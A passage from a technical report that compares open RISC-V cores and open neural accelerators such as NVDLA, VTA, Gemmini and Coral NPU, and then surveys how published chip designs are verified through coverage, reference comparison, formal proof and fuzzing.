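The 16.5 figure comes from a state-backed newspaper's report of the March launch, relayed in Design & Reuse's *China’s tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026). The 15.31 figure and the target of 26 come from Bao's November talk. The later figure is oddly lower, though a different version or compiler could explain it. Bao said that V2 is already in production chips but mentioned only code on GitHub for V3, so the 22 figure is probably a simulation result.

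SiFive's P550 is a reasonable commercial comparison because it was the strongest core in Lazzeri and Cassano's tests this year. In its launch announcement, carried by TechPowerUp, SiFive gave its own figure of 8.65 SPECint2006 points per GHz for the new design, which was not an independent measurement. The core runs at 1.4 GHz on the development board in HotHardware's *SiFive HiFive Premier P550 Review*, which would give a total of about 12 points.

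The first XiangShan chip's measured score per cycle was about four-fifths of what SiFive claimed for the P550, and its clock was slower. The current one may be well ahead. The Kunminghu cores in the V100 run at up to 2.1 GHz in a 12-nanometre process, not at the 3 GHz in 7 nanometres that Bao quoted. If the score of 15.31 points per GHz holds on that chip, the total would be about 32 points, more than two and a half times the P550's. Even if slow memory or less favourable compiler settings cut that total by a third, the open core would still lead comfortably.

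But the P550 is no longer the commercial state of the art. Alibaba launched the C950 in the same week as XiangShan's March release and called it the most powerful RISC-V core in the world. XiangShan probably trails the best Arm and x86 processors by more. In 2024, the XiangShan team wrote of "a big gap" between its processors and the industry's mainstream.

The V100 could settle much of this because it has XiangShan's cores and SpacemiT's own X100 cores on the same chip with the same memory. An outside tester with one server could run the same compiled programs on both.

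## Reading an open neural accelerator: NVDLA, VTA and Gemmini

An ordinary processor core can run a neural network, but slowly. In *Gemmini*, Genc, Kim and colleagues (2019) simulated a Rocket core with and without an accelerator on ResNet-50, a network that classifies pictures. The accelerator made it 2,670 times as fast, at 22.8 pictures a second, so Rocket alone would have needed almost two minutes per picture. That is slow even for a small core, at nearly 30 clock cycles for each of the roughly 4 billion multiplications ResNet-50 takes per picture. Better software would have narrowed the gap, but a core that starts one or two instructions per cycle would still be much slower than hundreds of small arithmetic units that all multiply in every cycle.

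### Why neural networks reduce to matrix multiplication

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums. To get each output, it multiplies every input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the products. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, which form a table, or matrix, of three rows and two columns. Multiplying the list of inputs by that matrix gives both outputs. If the layer handles many lists at once, such as a batch of pictures or all the words in a passage, the lists form a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two matrices.

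Neural networks that process images mostly use convolution, in which a small filter slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by its weights and sums the products. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image covers 27 values, three for each pixel. Software can copy those 27 values into one row of a matrix, do the same for every other position, and put each filter's weights in a column of another matrix. Multiplying the two matrices then gives the whole convolution. *FusionAccel* (Shi, 2019) describes this method, called im2col, as widely used in Caffe, an early software framework for neural networks. It takes extra memory because neighbouring positions overlap, so most values appear in several rows.

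Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply the numbers representing each word by several weight matrices. Their attention step, which relates words to one another, also multiplies together matrices that the network has just computed.

The remaining operations need much less arithmetic. They include activation functions (one common type replaces negative numbers with zero), pooling, which shrinks a picture by merging neighbouring values, and softmax, which turns scores into proportions. They still affect total speed, because the processor has to run any that the accelerator cannot.

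### A small multiplication, cycle by cycle

A systolic array is a grid of multiply-accumulate (MAC) units, each of which multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes data only to its neighbours. Google's TPU, a data-centre AI chip, is the best-known example. *Voyager* (Prabhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the weight-stationary type, in which every unit holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right, and partial sums from top to bottom.

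Suppose a 2 × 2 array holds the weights 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row. Two lists of inputs arrive, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The first number of each list enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one cycle later, when the partial sum from the top row arrives.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
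| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The outputs are (19, 22) for the first list and (43, 50) for the second. The array reads each input from memory once but uses it twice. A 16 × 16 array uses each input in 16 multiplications, and a partial sum passes through 16 units before it leaves the grid. Reusing inputs saves time and energy because fetching a number from memory takes far more of both than multiplying it.

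The example also wastes half the array, since the four units had 16 chances to multiply and used eight. In general, a batch of lists takes this many cycles to pass through:

cycles = lists + rows + columns − 2

A 16 × 16 array takes 46 cycles to process 16 lists, so its units are busy only 35% of the time. For 1,000 lists it takes 1,030 cycles, and its units are busy 97% of the time. Systolic arrays therefore suit long runs with the same weights. Prabhu and colleagues' design also loads the next set of weights while using the current one, which avoids a pause between runs.

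### Peak speed

A MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so:

peak speed = 2 × rows × columns × clock frequency

For a 16 × 16 array at 1 GHz, that is 2 × 16 × 16 × 1 billion = 512 billion operations per second, or 0.512 TOPS (trillion operations per second).

NVDLA and VTA arrange their multipliers differently, but the formula still works if "rows" means the number of products in each sum and "columns" means the number of sums per cycle. The large NVDLA configuration multiplies 64 inputs by the weights of 32 filters at once. VTA's default block size is 16, the same as its forerunner's. *TVM* (2018), the paper on the compiler that VTA relies on, describes that forerunner running at 200 MHz on a cheap FPGA board.

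| Design | MACs per cycle | Clock | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDLA large, 8-bit | 2,048 | 1 GHz | 4.096 TOPS |
| NVDLA large, 16-bit | 1,024 | 1 GHz | 2.048 TOPS |
| NVDLA small, 8-bit | 64 | 1 GHz | 0.128 TOPS |
| VTA default, 8-bit | 256 | 200 MHz | 0.102 TOPS |
| Gemmini as tested, 16 × 16 | 256 | 1 GHz | 0.512 TOPS |

The 1 GHz clock for NVDLA comes from Nvidia's own estimates. VTA's figure is low because of the FPGA, and the same array would match Gemmini's peak at 1 GHz. All of these peaks are small next to those of data-centre AI chips, which reach thousands of TOPS.

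### NVDLA, a commercial block in the open

Nvidia opened the RTL of its Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) in 2017 under its own permissive licence with a patent grant. According to Nvidia, the design is based on Xavier, its processor for self-driving cars. In 2019 Nvidia wrote that the same NVDLA shipped in the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines. NVDLA therefore has the best evidence of the three older designs that it works in a product. Xavier's successor, Orin, also has accelerators of this family (discussed in the developer-forum thread *CBUF size of NVDLA on Orin*), but the published files come from the Xavier generation.

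Nvidia's *NVDLA Primer* lists separate blocks for convolution, activation functions, pooling, normalisation and rearranging data. A builder can resize most of them or leave them out. Convolution does most of the work, and Nvidia's *Unit Description* divides it into five stages:

1. A memory unit fetches inputs and weights.
2. A 512-kilobyte buffer keeps them close to the multipliers.
3. A controller chooses which slices to multiply in each cycle.
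4. The MAC array multiplies them and adds up the products within each slice.
5. An accumulator adds these partial sums together until each output is complete.

In 8-bit mode, the array takes a slice of 64 input values each cycle and multiplies it by the matching 64 weights from each of 32 filters. It normally keeps those weights for 16 to 32 cycles while new slices arrive. Finished outputs can go straight to the activation and pooling blocks without passing through main memory.

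For 3 × 3 filters, NVDLA can also use the Winograd method, which rearranges the sums so that computing four outputs takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, plus some extra additions. On layers that suit the method, NVDLA can do up to 2.25 times as much useful work as it could with the direct method on the same number of MACs.

Nvidia's *Integrator’s Manual* names the two standard configurations nv_large and nv_small, and Nvidia also documents an intermediate one with 256 multipliers. In a small system, the main processor manages every step. A large one can have its own microcontroller and a second connection to fast on-chip memory. Nvidia estimates that a version with 2,048 multipliers would occupy 3.3 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process and draw up to 766 milliwatts, compared with 0.55 square millimetres and 55 milliwatts for one with 64. The larger version has 32 times as many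 multipliers but only six times the area, because both need buffers and control logic.

NVDLA's compiler was closed-source at first. In its roadmap, Nvidia promised source code for the rest of the software but only a binary version of the compiler, with its source to follow. In July 2019, Shi wrote that the parser, compiler and optimiser were still closed, and that the open software ran only pre-generated files for a restricted set of networks. Nvidia published the compiler's source the following month, in release 1.2.0-OC.

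So for about two years, people could alter the hardware but not the compiler that made it useful. SiFive, which has worked on combining NVDLA with its own RISC-V cores, says compiler optimisations can make larger configurations run at up to three times the speed. A builder with only the RTL could therefore lose much of the accelerator's performance.

Nvidia has published no later software release, but others still use the design. *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025) connects the small configuration to a commercial 32-bit RISC-V core on an FPGA and runs ResNet-50 and two smaller networks without an operating system.

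### VTA and its compiler

The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) came from the University of Washington in 2018 as a research tool. Moreau, Chen and colleagues (2018) announced it as part of a complete system with drivers, a simulator and a compiler. The compiler is TVM, an open project that turns neural networks from common frameworks into code for many kinds of hardware.

VTA has four modules. The fetch module reads instructions from main memory and sorts them into three queues, one for each of the other modules. The load module copies inputs and weights into on-chip memory, the compute module does the arithmetic, and the store module writes the results back. Because each has its own queue, the load module can bring in the next block of data while the compute module works on the current one.

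The modules use tokens to avoid getting ahead of one another, as Apache TVM's *VTA Hardware Guide* explains. When the load module fills a buffer, it puts a token in a queue to the compute module, which waits for the token before reading the buffer. The compute module sends a token back when it has finished with the data, and the load module waits for that token before overwriting the buffer. The compute and store modules exchange tokens in the same way. Each module works through its instructions in order, so the arrival of a token is enough and the token itself carries no information.

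The compiler decides where the tokens go, and a missing token would give wrong answers. In TVM's tests on VTA's forerunner, the busiest layer used 88% of the arithmetic units' capacity with this overlap and 70% without it.

Inside the compute module, one unit multiplies matrices and another does simpler operations such as activation functions. According to *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* (Moreau, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the multiplier computes each sum with a tree of adders, though a builder could substitute a systolic array. Inputs and weights have 8 bits or fewer, and the running totals have up to 32 bits so that they don't overflow.

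The measurements come from two FPGA boards that cost $65 and $250. On the $65 board, VTA ran ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, 4.4 times as fast as the board's Arm processor. On the $250 board, it ran ResNet-50 3.8 times as fast as the Arm processor and 2.1 times as fast as a mobile graphics chip on a similarly priced board. These ratios favour VTA because it used 8-bit integers, while the Arm processors used 32-bit floating-point numbers and the graphics chip used 16-bit ones, which take more computation.

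VTA depends on TVM more closely than most hardware depends on a particular compiler. Changing the array size or number format also changes VTA's instructions, so a program compiled for one version may not run on another. TVM handles this by generating new code for each version. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TVM project later deprecated VTA. The RTL remained available, but no one still maintained the main software for turning a trained network into a program that runs on it.

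Faure-Gignoux and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA wrote a replacement compiler from scratch in Python. They wanted aviation regulators to be able to follow it step by step, which is difficult with TVM because it applies so many transformations. So far they have used it on VTA's simulators to run LeNet-5, a 1990s network much smaller than those that ran on VTA in 2018. The Swiss company Daedalean, which develops AI for aircraft, runs its networks on an accelerator inspired by VTA.

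### Gemmini, an accelerator inside a whole chip

Gemmini is a generator from the University of California, Berkeley, written in Chisel like Rocket and BOOM. A builder chooses the size of the array, the memories, the number format and the optional blocks, and the generator produces the RTL along with a file that describes the resulting hardware to the software.

The array is made of tiles, and each tile is made of units that perform one MAC per cycle. Registers separate the tiles but not the units inside a tile. One unit per tile gives a systolic array like the TPU's, while large tiles form long chains of additions that finish in a single cycle, much as in NVDLA.

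Genc and colleagues synthesised both extremes with 256 units. The systolic version could run at 2.7 times the clock frequency of the other because it did less work in each cycle, but its extra registers made it 1.8 times as large and tripled its power use. The better choice depends on whether speed or power is the builder's tighter constraint.

Two memories feed the array. The scratchpad holds inputs and weights and, unlike a cache, contains only what the software puts there. The accumulator holds the running totals in a wider number format. In Genc and colleagues' layout for Intel's 22-nanometre process, the 256-kilobyte scratchpad took up 53% of the area and the 64-kilobyte accumulator 14%. The array itself took up 11%, less than the Rocket core beside it. Most of an accelerator's area is memory, so the number of multipliers is a poor guide to its size or cost.

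Gemmini's main advantage over NVDLA and VTA is that it plugs into Chipyard, Berkeley's framework for building SoCs. Chipyard supplies the rest of the chip, including Rocket or BOOM cores, shared caches and standard peripherals, and the complete system boots Linux.

It also supports virtual memory, in which each program has its own private set of addresses and hardware translates them into real ones. Programmers can therefore give the accelerator the same addresses they use on the processor. Translation takes time, but a small table of recent translations usually avoids the delay. Genc and colleagues found that a table with four entries, plus registers that track the last page read and the last page written, came within 2% of the best speed they recorded. This works because 87% of successive reads fall on the same page of memory.

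Running a full operating system also exposed faults that simpler tests had missed, including a deadlock that occurred only when Linux switched between programs at particular moments.

Gemmini accelerators exist as test chips in TSMC's 16-nanometre and Intel's 22-nanometre processes. However, the speeds that Genc and colleagues report come from a cycle-accurate simulation of the complete system on FPGAs.

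### Why real networks run below the peak

At 4 billion MACs per picture, 256 MAC units running at 1 GHz could process at most about 64 pictures a second. The table compares maximums calculated this way with Nvidia's estimates for NVDLA and the simulated result for Gemmini, all for ResNet-50 at 1 GHz.

| Design | MACs per cycle | Ceiling, pictures per second | Reported | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
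| NVDLA (estimate) | 2,048 | 512 | 269 | 53% |
| NVDLA (estimate) | 512 | 128 | 93 | 73% |
| NVDLA (estimate) | 256 | 64 | 46 | 72% |
| NVDLA (estimate) | 64 | 16 | 7.3 | 46% |
| Gemmini (simulation) | 256 | 64 | 22.8 | 36% |

Genc and colleagues call Gemmini's results comparable to NVDLA's with the same number of units, but Nvidia's estimate for 256 MACs is twice as high as Gemmini's figure. Nvidia calculated its estimate for the accelerator alone, while Gemmini's figure is for a system that includes a processor, shared caches and Linux. A complete NVDLA system would therefore probably perform below Nvidia's estimate.

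Memory is one reason for the shortfall. By Nvidia's rule, a layer takes as long as the slowest of reading its data, multiplying, and writing its results. Going from 256 to 2,048 MACs raises peak throughput eightfold, but Nvidia's performance estimate rises less than sixfold, even though it assumes four times the memory bandwidth.

The shape of a layer also affects how many multipliers do useful work. NVDLA takes 64 values in each slice, so a layer that can supply only 16 leaves three-quarters of the multipliers idle. VTA's compiler pads every matrix with zeros until its sides are multiples of the block size, and the hardware then multiplies the zeros.

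Some layers hardly reuse their data. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, filters each channel of an image separately, so the array uses each input it fetches in very few multiplications. The network needs less than a tenth of ResNet-50's arithmetic, but Gemmini ran it more slowly, at 18.7 images a second, using about 2% of the array's capacity.

NVDLA has a similar problem with fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per input. Loading the next weights takes 16 cycles and using them takes one, so efficiency falls to 6.25%. Processing 16 or more inputs together fixes this, but only when at least 16 are waiting.

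Finally, the processor can limit how fast the whole network runs. On VTA's forerunner, the convolutions moved to the accelerator ran 40 times as fast as on the board's Arm processor, but the layers left on the processor then took most of the running time. If convolutions took 90% of the original running time, speeding them up 40 times would make the whole network only about eight times as fast.

A builder can reduce this dependence by moving work from the processor into the accelerator, as Genc and colleagues did in Gemmini. When the processor rearranged the images (a step called im2col), replacing the Rocket core with the larger BOOM core doubled the speed. Once they added a small block to the accelerator to do the rearranging, the choice of core hardly mattered.

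### Newer open designs

Voyager, from Stanford University, is a generator like Gemmini but starts from C++, which a synthesis tool converts into RTL. Prabhu and colleagues report up to 61% less running time and up to 56% less area than earlier generators, including Gemmini and NVDLA, in the same hardware configuration. They also report keeping the array busy up to 99.8% of the time. These are the best results among many combinations, so typical gains will be smaller. The figures suggest that much of the older designs' shortfall came from how they moved and scheduled data rather than from limits inherent in this kind of hardware.

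Voyager also improves on software and number formats. Its compiler accepts models from PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use, whereas NVDLA's was built around Caffe. Voyager supports microscaling, in which a small group of low-precision numbers shares one scaling factor. In Prabhu and colleagues' tests, microscaled integers kept accuracy within 1% of 32-bit floating point.

Google's Coral NPU is the closest of these accelerators to market. It is a small accelerator for watches, earphones and glasses, built around a 32-bit RISC-V core with vector and matrix units. Google first released it in 2023 as part of a research project and relaunched it in October 2025. Google's *Coral NPU datasheet* gives 256 MACs per cycle, and InfoQ (2025) reports 512 billion operations per second at a few milliwatts. By the formula, these figures imply a 1 GHz clock and the same peak as the Gemmini array.

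The first chips with Coral NPU are in Synaptics' SL2610 family, according to CNX Software's *Google’s open-source, RISC-V-based Coral NPU is integrated into Synaptics SL2610 Edge AI* (2025). Jon Peddie Research describes the AI engine in one of them, the SL2619, as the first production use of the design. The engine is rated at 1 TOPS, twice the peak of Google's base version, so Synaptics must have enlarged the design, raised its clock or added its own hardware. The 1 TOPS rating therefore does not apply to the published files.

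Coral NPU is also the best maintained of these accelerators. Google lists documentation changes in most months of 2026. The October changes include pages on the matrix unit and a new compiler, and the November changes include revised specifications for a future version. InfoQ notes that Coral NPU uses CHERI, which confines each piece of software to its own part of memory. This protects the user's data but is not a governance feature.

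Vortex, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is an open graphics processor based on RISC-V. It runs ordinary parallel programs, so new types of neural network need new software but not new circuits. However, a general-purpose design uses a larger share of its area and energy to handle instructions than a matrix array does.

### Transformers and training

The older designs date from a time when convolutions dominated, and this now limits them more than their speed does.

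| Design | Number formats | Silicon | Latest dated milestone | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVDLA | 8- and 16-bit integer, 16-bit floating point | Nvidia's Xavier products | Compiler source, August 2019 | No block for softmax |
| VTA | Integers up to 8 bits, totals up to 32 | FPGAs only | New compiler, September 2025, after TVM dropped it | Not demonstrated |
| Gemmini | Integer and floating point | Test chips at 16 and 22 nm | Conference paper, 2021 | Runs BERT with help from the processor |
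| Voyager | Integer, floating point, microscaled and custom | RTL intended for tape-out | Paper, 2025 | Yes |
| Coral NPU | 8- and 16-bit integer, 16- and 32-bit floating point | Synaptics chips | Revised roadmap, November 2026 | Yes, small ones |

NVDLA could do a transformer's multiplications by weight matrices, which are the same operation as a fully connected layer. But its convolution unit is designed to multiply by trained weights, and attention multiplies two matrices that the network computes as it runs. Softmax would have to run on the processor or through a workaround built from other blocks.

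Gemmini ran BERT, an early language model, 144 times as fast as Rocket alone, compared with 2,670 times for ResNet-50. BERT's gain was most likely smaller because more of its work stays on the processor.

Voyager handles softmax in a separate vector unit that passes over the data three times. The first pass finds the largest score. The second subtracts it from every score, raises e to the power of each result and adds up the exponentials. The third recomputes each exponential and divides it by the total. The same unit performs the other small steps of a transformer, so the processor does not have to.

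The Synaptics board runs Google's Gemma 3 270M, a language model with 270 million weights, without a cloud connection, according to The Decoder's *Google launches a tiny board that runs Gemma 3 locally*. The model's speed depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver the weights. To produce one word or part of a word, the model uses each weight about once. That takes about 540 million operations, or about half a millisecond at 1 TOPS. At one byte per weight, memory would have to deliver 270 megabytes in that time, or about 500 gigabytes per second. A small board's memory supplies only a few percent of that, so the array is idle most of the time.

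Training is harder still, because each example takes roughly three times the arithmetic of running the network. The chip must also store intermediate results from every layer and represent very small corrections to the weights, which normally requires floating-point numbers. Nvidia designed NVDLA to run trained networks, and VTA's 8-bit integers are too coarse for ordinary training. Gemmini can generate floating-point arrays, and Genc and colleagues mention training as a reason for this, but all five networks they tested were already trained. A builder who wanted to train models on Gemmini would have to write most of the training software.

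## Checking whether a published design is correct

A fast chip is of little use if it hangs or gives wrong answers, and a builder who discovers this after manufacture has few ways to fix it. A software company can send its users a corrected program the same day, but correcting a circuit takes another tape-out and, for chips already sold, a replacement. Jia, You and colleagues (2026) note in *VSpector* that manufacturers can usually only disable the faulty feature, which often makes the chip much slower.

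Intel and AMD can correct some faults after sale by updating a chip's microcode, a layer of internal instructions. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) points out that RISC-V chips lack this remedy. The paper reports a short instruction sequence that lets any program halt the XuanTie C906, a smaller relative of the C910, and no mitigation exists for it.

A bug's severity also depends on who uses the chip. A cloud company can't offer a chip on which one customer's program can read another's data. A group that runs only its own AI software could accept that flaw and could often program around a single faulty instruction, but it could not work around a chip that fails to start or corrupts memory under heavy load. Faults in basic operation therefore matter more than most security flaws to an analyst judging how much AI computing an open design makes possible.

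### Module tests and coverage

Testing usually starts with single blocks. An engineer connects one block, such as a divider, to a simulated test bench, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. These tests run quickly and show which block is faulty, but they miss faults in how blocks work together.

They also miss situations that nobody thought to include. *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal*, from YosysHQ, a company that makes free chip-design tools, describes a divider that could fail if someone reset the processor during a division. With unlucky timing, the first division after the reset immediately returned the old answer. A test that always starts with an idle divider would never reveal this bug.

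Coverage measures show which parts of a design the tests have exercised. Code coverage counts the lines and branches of RTL that ran and the signals that switched. Functional coverage counts situations that engineers listed in advance, such as an interrupt during a division. The two can differ widely. In lowRISC's results for an OpenTitan block that controls an analogue-to-digital converter, the tests reached 96.1% code coverage but only 13.6% functional coverage.

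Neither measure shows that the answers were right, because a test that runs the divider and ignores the result raises code coverage as much as one that checks it. Low coverage is therefore a clear warning that testing is incomplete, but reaching high coverage is not enough to show that a design is correct. *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead* (Chattar, 2020) gives a commercial standard from Arm: 95% line and branch coverage, an explanation for every gap, and no failures in the regression tests, which a team reruns after each change.

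### Comparing a core with Spike, one instruction at a time

Engineers often check RISC-V cores against Spike, a free program that simulates what each instruction should do without modelling a pipeline. Each time the core retires an instruction (completes it for good), they compare the instruction's address and any register it changed with Spike's results for the same program.

The jump instruction JALR adds a constant to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. Some designers forget to clear the bit, and YosysHQ found this bug in several cores. Compilers usually produce sums that are already even, so a core with the bug can boot Linux and run ordinary programs without trouble.

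Suppose a test program puts the odd number 0x80001005 in register x5 and then executes `jalr x1, 0(x5)`.

| Step | Spike | Faulty core |
|---|---|---|
| Load x5 | x5 = 0x80001005 | x5 = 0x80001005 |
| Execute the jump | Clears the lowest bit and jumps to 0x80001004 | Keeps the odd address and raises an exception |
| Retire the next instruction | Address 0x80001004 | Address 0x80000100, where the exception handler starts |

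The addresses differ in the last row, so the test stops there and the engineer has to look back only one or two instructions. Without the comparison, the exception handler might return to the program, which could then finish with a plausible result.

lowRISC's *Ibex Regression Results* (2025) contains real examples. In one test, Ibex retired the instruction at address 8000d262 when Spike had gone to 8000287c. In another, Ibex wrote 1800 to a register where Spike had 80. Such a mismatch can also come from a mistake in the test bench, so somebody has to investigate each one.

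The comparison requires a way to observe the core, and YosysHQ's *RISC-V Formal Interface (RVFI)* provides one by defining standard signals with which a core reports each retired instruction. RISC-V International (2025) describes TestRIG, which uses an extended form of this interface to send the same random instructions to any two RISC-V implementations until their results differ. Such tools are also becoming easier to get. *Martin Fink's Ferrite Engineering Lifts the Lid on 'Schrödinger's Instruction'* (De Vile, 2026) describes a free viewer that turns these signals into a readable list of instructions and checks them against the specification.

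Comparing a core with a reference misses a bug when the reference has the same bug or leaves out the behaviour involved. Jia and colleagues checked 25 bugs in XiangShan against NEMU, a simulator that the XiangShan team maintains for the same purpose as Spike. Nine were in NEMU too. Another seven concerned behaviour that NEMU simplifies or copies from the core under test. A comparison could have exposed the other nine, but only if somebody had written the right test program.

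Comparing results also can't detect a core that computes correctly but leaks secrets through its timing. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests Rocket and BOOM for such leaks. The weaknesses that Lazzeri and Cassano found in BOOM, CVA6 and NOEL-V are of this kind, because instructions that the core starts and then cancels leave traces that another program can measure.

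### Formal proof

A formal tool tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input. For the faulty jump, an engineer could write the property "the address after a JALR is always even". The tool would then produce a counterexample, even if nobody had thought to test an odd sum.

Proof is particularly good at finding bugs that depend on rare timing. YosysHQ lists several in forwarding, a shortcut that passes a result to the next instruction before that result reaches the register. These bugs often appeared only when a particular sequence of instructions happened at the same time as, for example, the end of a memory access.

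A proof covers only the properties someone has written down, and it is only as good as their reading of the specification. Proofs about large designs also take a great deal of computation. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) explains that engineers often have to replace parts of a real design with simplified versions before a proof will finish. A bug in a replaced part can then go undetected.

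Proofs also go out of date. According to YosysHQ, some teams corrected a bug and later put it back because someone misread the standard and thought the correction was an error.

### Fuzzing and the Cascade results

A fuzzer generates large numbers of random programs and looks for wrong behaviour. It needs no list of properties, and it tries combinations that no engineer would write. But random programs tend to leave their intended path almost at once. In the median test from an earlier fuzzer, DifuzzRTL, only 1.7% of the random instructions ran.

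Solt and colleagues designed Cascade to avoid this. It works in four steps:

1. Generate a long random program whose jumps don't depend on its calculations.
2. Run it on a simulator and record the values in the registers.
3. Rewrite the program so that those values determine where it jumps.
4. Run it on the core. A correct core reaches the end, but one wrong value usually sends the program to the wrong place, and it never finishes.

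Cascade then cuts the failing program down to the few instructions that trigger the bug. The researchers tested six open cores in 2024 and found 37 new bugs: 14 in VexRiscv, ten in CVA6, six in PicoRV32, five in Kronos, two in BOOM and none in Rocket. Most bugs appeared within 17 minutes with 64 processes running at once.

| Type of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in certain internal states | 12 | Kronos can use an outdated value after two quick writes to one register |
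| Missing or unwanted exception | 11 | VexRiscv permits some operations on a floating-point unit that is switched off |
| Result always wrong | 4 | BOOM ignores the rounding mode given in some divisions |
| Wrong status flag | 4 | CVA6 fails to mark some results as inexact |
| Hang | 3 | PicoRV32 stops when a program uses certain control registers |
| Wrong performance counter | 3 | BOOM's count of retired instructions is off after software sets it |

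The researchers also found a bug in Yosys, a free synthesis tool, that caused it to turn CVA6's floating-point RTL into a circuit that behaved differently from the RTL. Testing the RTL cannot catch errors introduced during synthesis, so a careful team also checks the synthesised circuit.

When a fuzzer finds no bugs in a processor, that is only limited evidence that the design is correct. In the Encarsia study, which Jia and colleagues cite, researchers planted bugs in processors, and current fuzzers missed many of them, including some that produced visibly wrong results.

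### FPGAs and finished chips

In RTL simulation, Thomas and colleagues measured only 110 random test instructions a second on the published C906 and 26 on the larger C910. Engineers can load the same RTL onto an FPGA and run an operating system on it for hours, which exposes faults such as Gemmini's deadlock under Linux. Each round of processor verification takes longer than the last because engineers add every newly discovered case to the regression suite. *ISAAC* (2025) uses FPGAs to speed up this process.

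Engineers can see much less of what happens inside a core on an FPGA than in a simulation. They also can't use an FPGA to check whether the final layout will work, because the FPGA's own wiring takes the place of the physical design.

Tests on a finished chip cover the layout and manufacturing as well as the RTL, and they run even faster. Thomas and colleagues ran the same short instruction sequences on eight commercial RISC-V processors, at between 18,000 and 59,000 instructions a second, and investigated whenever one processor's result differed from the rest. This method needs no source code, but it finds bugs too late to fix them in the chip being tested.

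They found GhostWrite, their best-known discovery, in less than a second of testing. On the C910 and its relative the C920, one faulty vector instruction treats a program's virtual address as a physical one. Any program can therefore write to any part of memory, bypassing the protection that separates programs from one another and from the operating system. The researchers used the flaw to take complete control of test machines. They told T-Head about it in February 2024 and published it that August, according to *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024).

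The only mitigation is to switch off the vector unit, which processes many numbers at once. Linux has done this on the affected chips since version 6.14. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, switching it off made copying memory up to 33% slower on the C910. The slowdown would probably be greater for AI work, which relies heavily on vector arithmetic.

The GhostWrite flaw is in the C910 chip but not in the published RTL, because T-Head left the vector unit out of the files it released. A builder who used those files would avoid the flaw but have no vector unit. The fault that halts the C906, by contrast, is in both the chip and the published RTL. A chip's record is therefore strong evidence about the published RTL only if the chip and the RTL are the same design.

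### Recent findings in open cores

Jia and colleagues looked for bugs in CVA6 and XiangShan without running any programs. A language model extracted thousands of rules from the official RISC-V documents, found the lines of RTL that implement each rule, and judged whether those lines obeyed it. The model then rechecked each suspected violation against the full documents and the rest of the code.

The model reported 217 violations, and the researchers confirmed 148 of them by hand. These came from 73 separate bugs, 48 in CVA6 and 25 in XiangShan. Forty-two of the bugs were new, and by September 2026 the developers had fixed 19 of them and confirmed another 11. In one of the fixed bugs, which closely resembles the JALR example, two of CVA6's jump instructions for compact code did not clear the lowest bit of the address.

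The researchers also ran a leading fuzzer, DiveFuzz, for 24 hours on each core. It found two of the 73 bugs and none of the new ones, but it found four known bugs that the language model had missed. Using the model cost $909 in total, so an assessor with a small budget could repeat the work on another core. But about a third of the model's reports were wrong, and identifying those required people who could read both the RTL and the specification.

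Fuzzers have also continued to find bugs. *SimFuzz* (2026) reports 17 in Rocket, BOOM and XiangShan, 14 of them previously unknown. Seven received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

*ReFuzz* (2025) shows how reuse spreads a fault. Rocket and two versions of BOOM count some instructions they should leave out, because all three use the same Rocket module. The error is small, but it would affect any metering scheme that relied on performance counters.

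Finding a fault does not guarantee that it will be fixed. *GoldenFuzz* (2025) reports that CVA6 lets software select the reverse order for storing the bytes of a number, but the setting has no effect. Jia and colleagues found what appears to be the same fault in code from January 2026, and their list, which runs to 9 September, shows no fix.

### What a bug count means

A long list of bugs can mean that a core is poor or that many people have examined it closely. Cascade found no new bugs in Rocket, but developers of earlier fuzzers had already tested that core and reported a fault in its instruction counter, which Cascade reproduced. VexRiscv's 14 bugs may partly reflect less attention from earlier researchers.

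The comparison between CVA6 and XiangShan is fairer because Jia and colleagues used the same method on both. They found 20 bugs per thousand rules in CVA6 and about eight in XiangShan, even though XiangShan is the larger design. XiangShan may have had better testing.

But CVA6 also has many optional features, and several of its bugs appear only in 32-bit versions or with certain extensions enabled. The language model may also be worse at analyzing XiangShan's Chisel code than CVA6's SystemVerilog. When it checked the rules for ordinary instructions, 36 of its 48 reports on CVA6 were correct, compared with 4 of 10 on XiangShan.

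A closed core can have few known bugs because outsiders can't read its design. GoldenFuzz found two new vulnerabilities in a commercial core, the BA51-H. Thomas and colleagues found instructions that halt the closed C908 and SpacemiT's X60. They also found that SiFive's P550 accepts almost 42 million undocumented instruction codes. Commercial customers may receive private test records that let them determine whether a core is correct, but the public can't compare those records with the ones for open cores.

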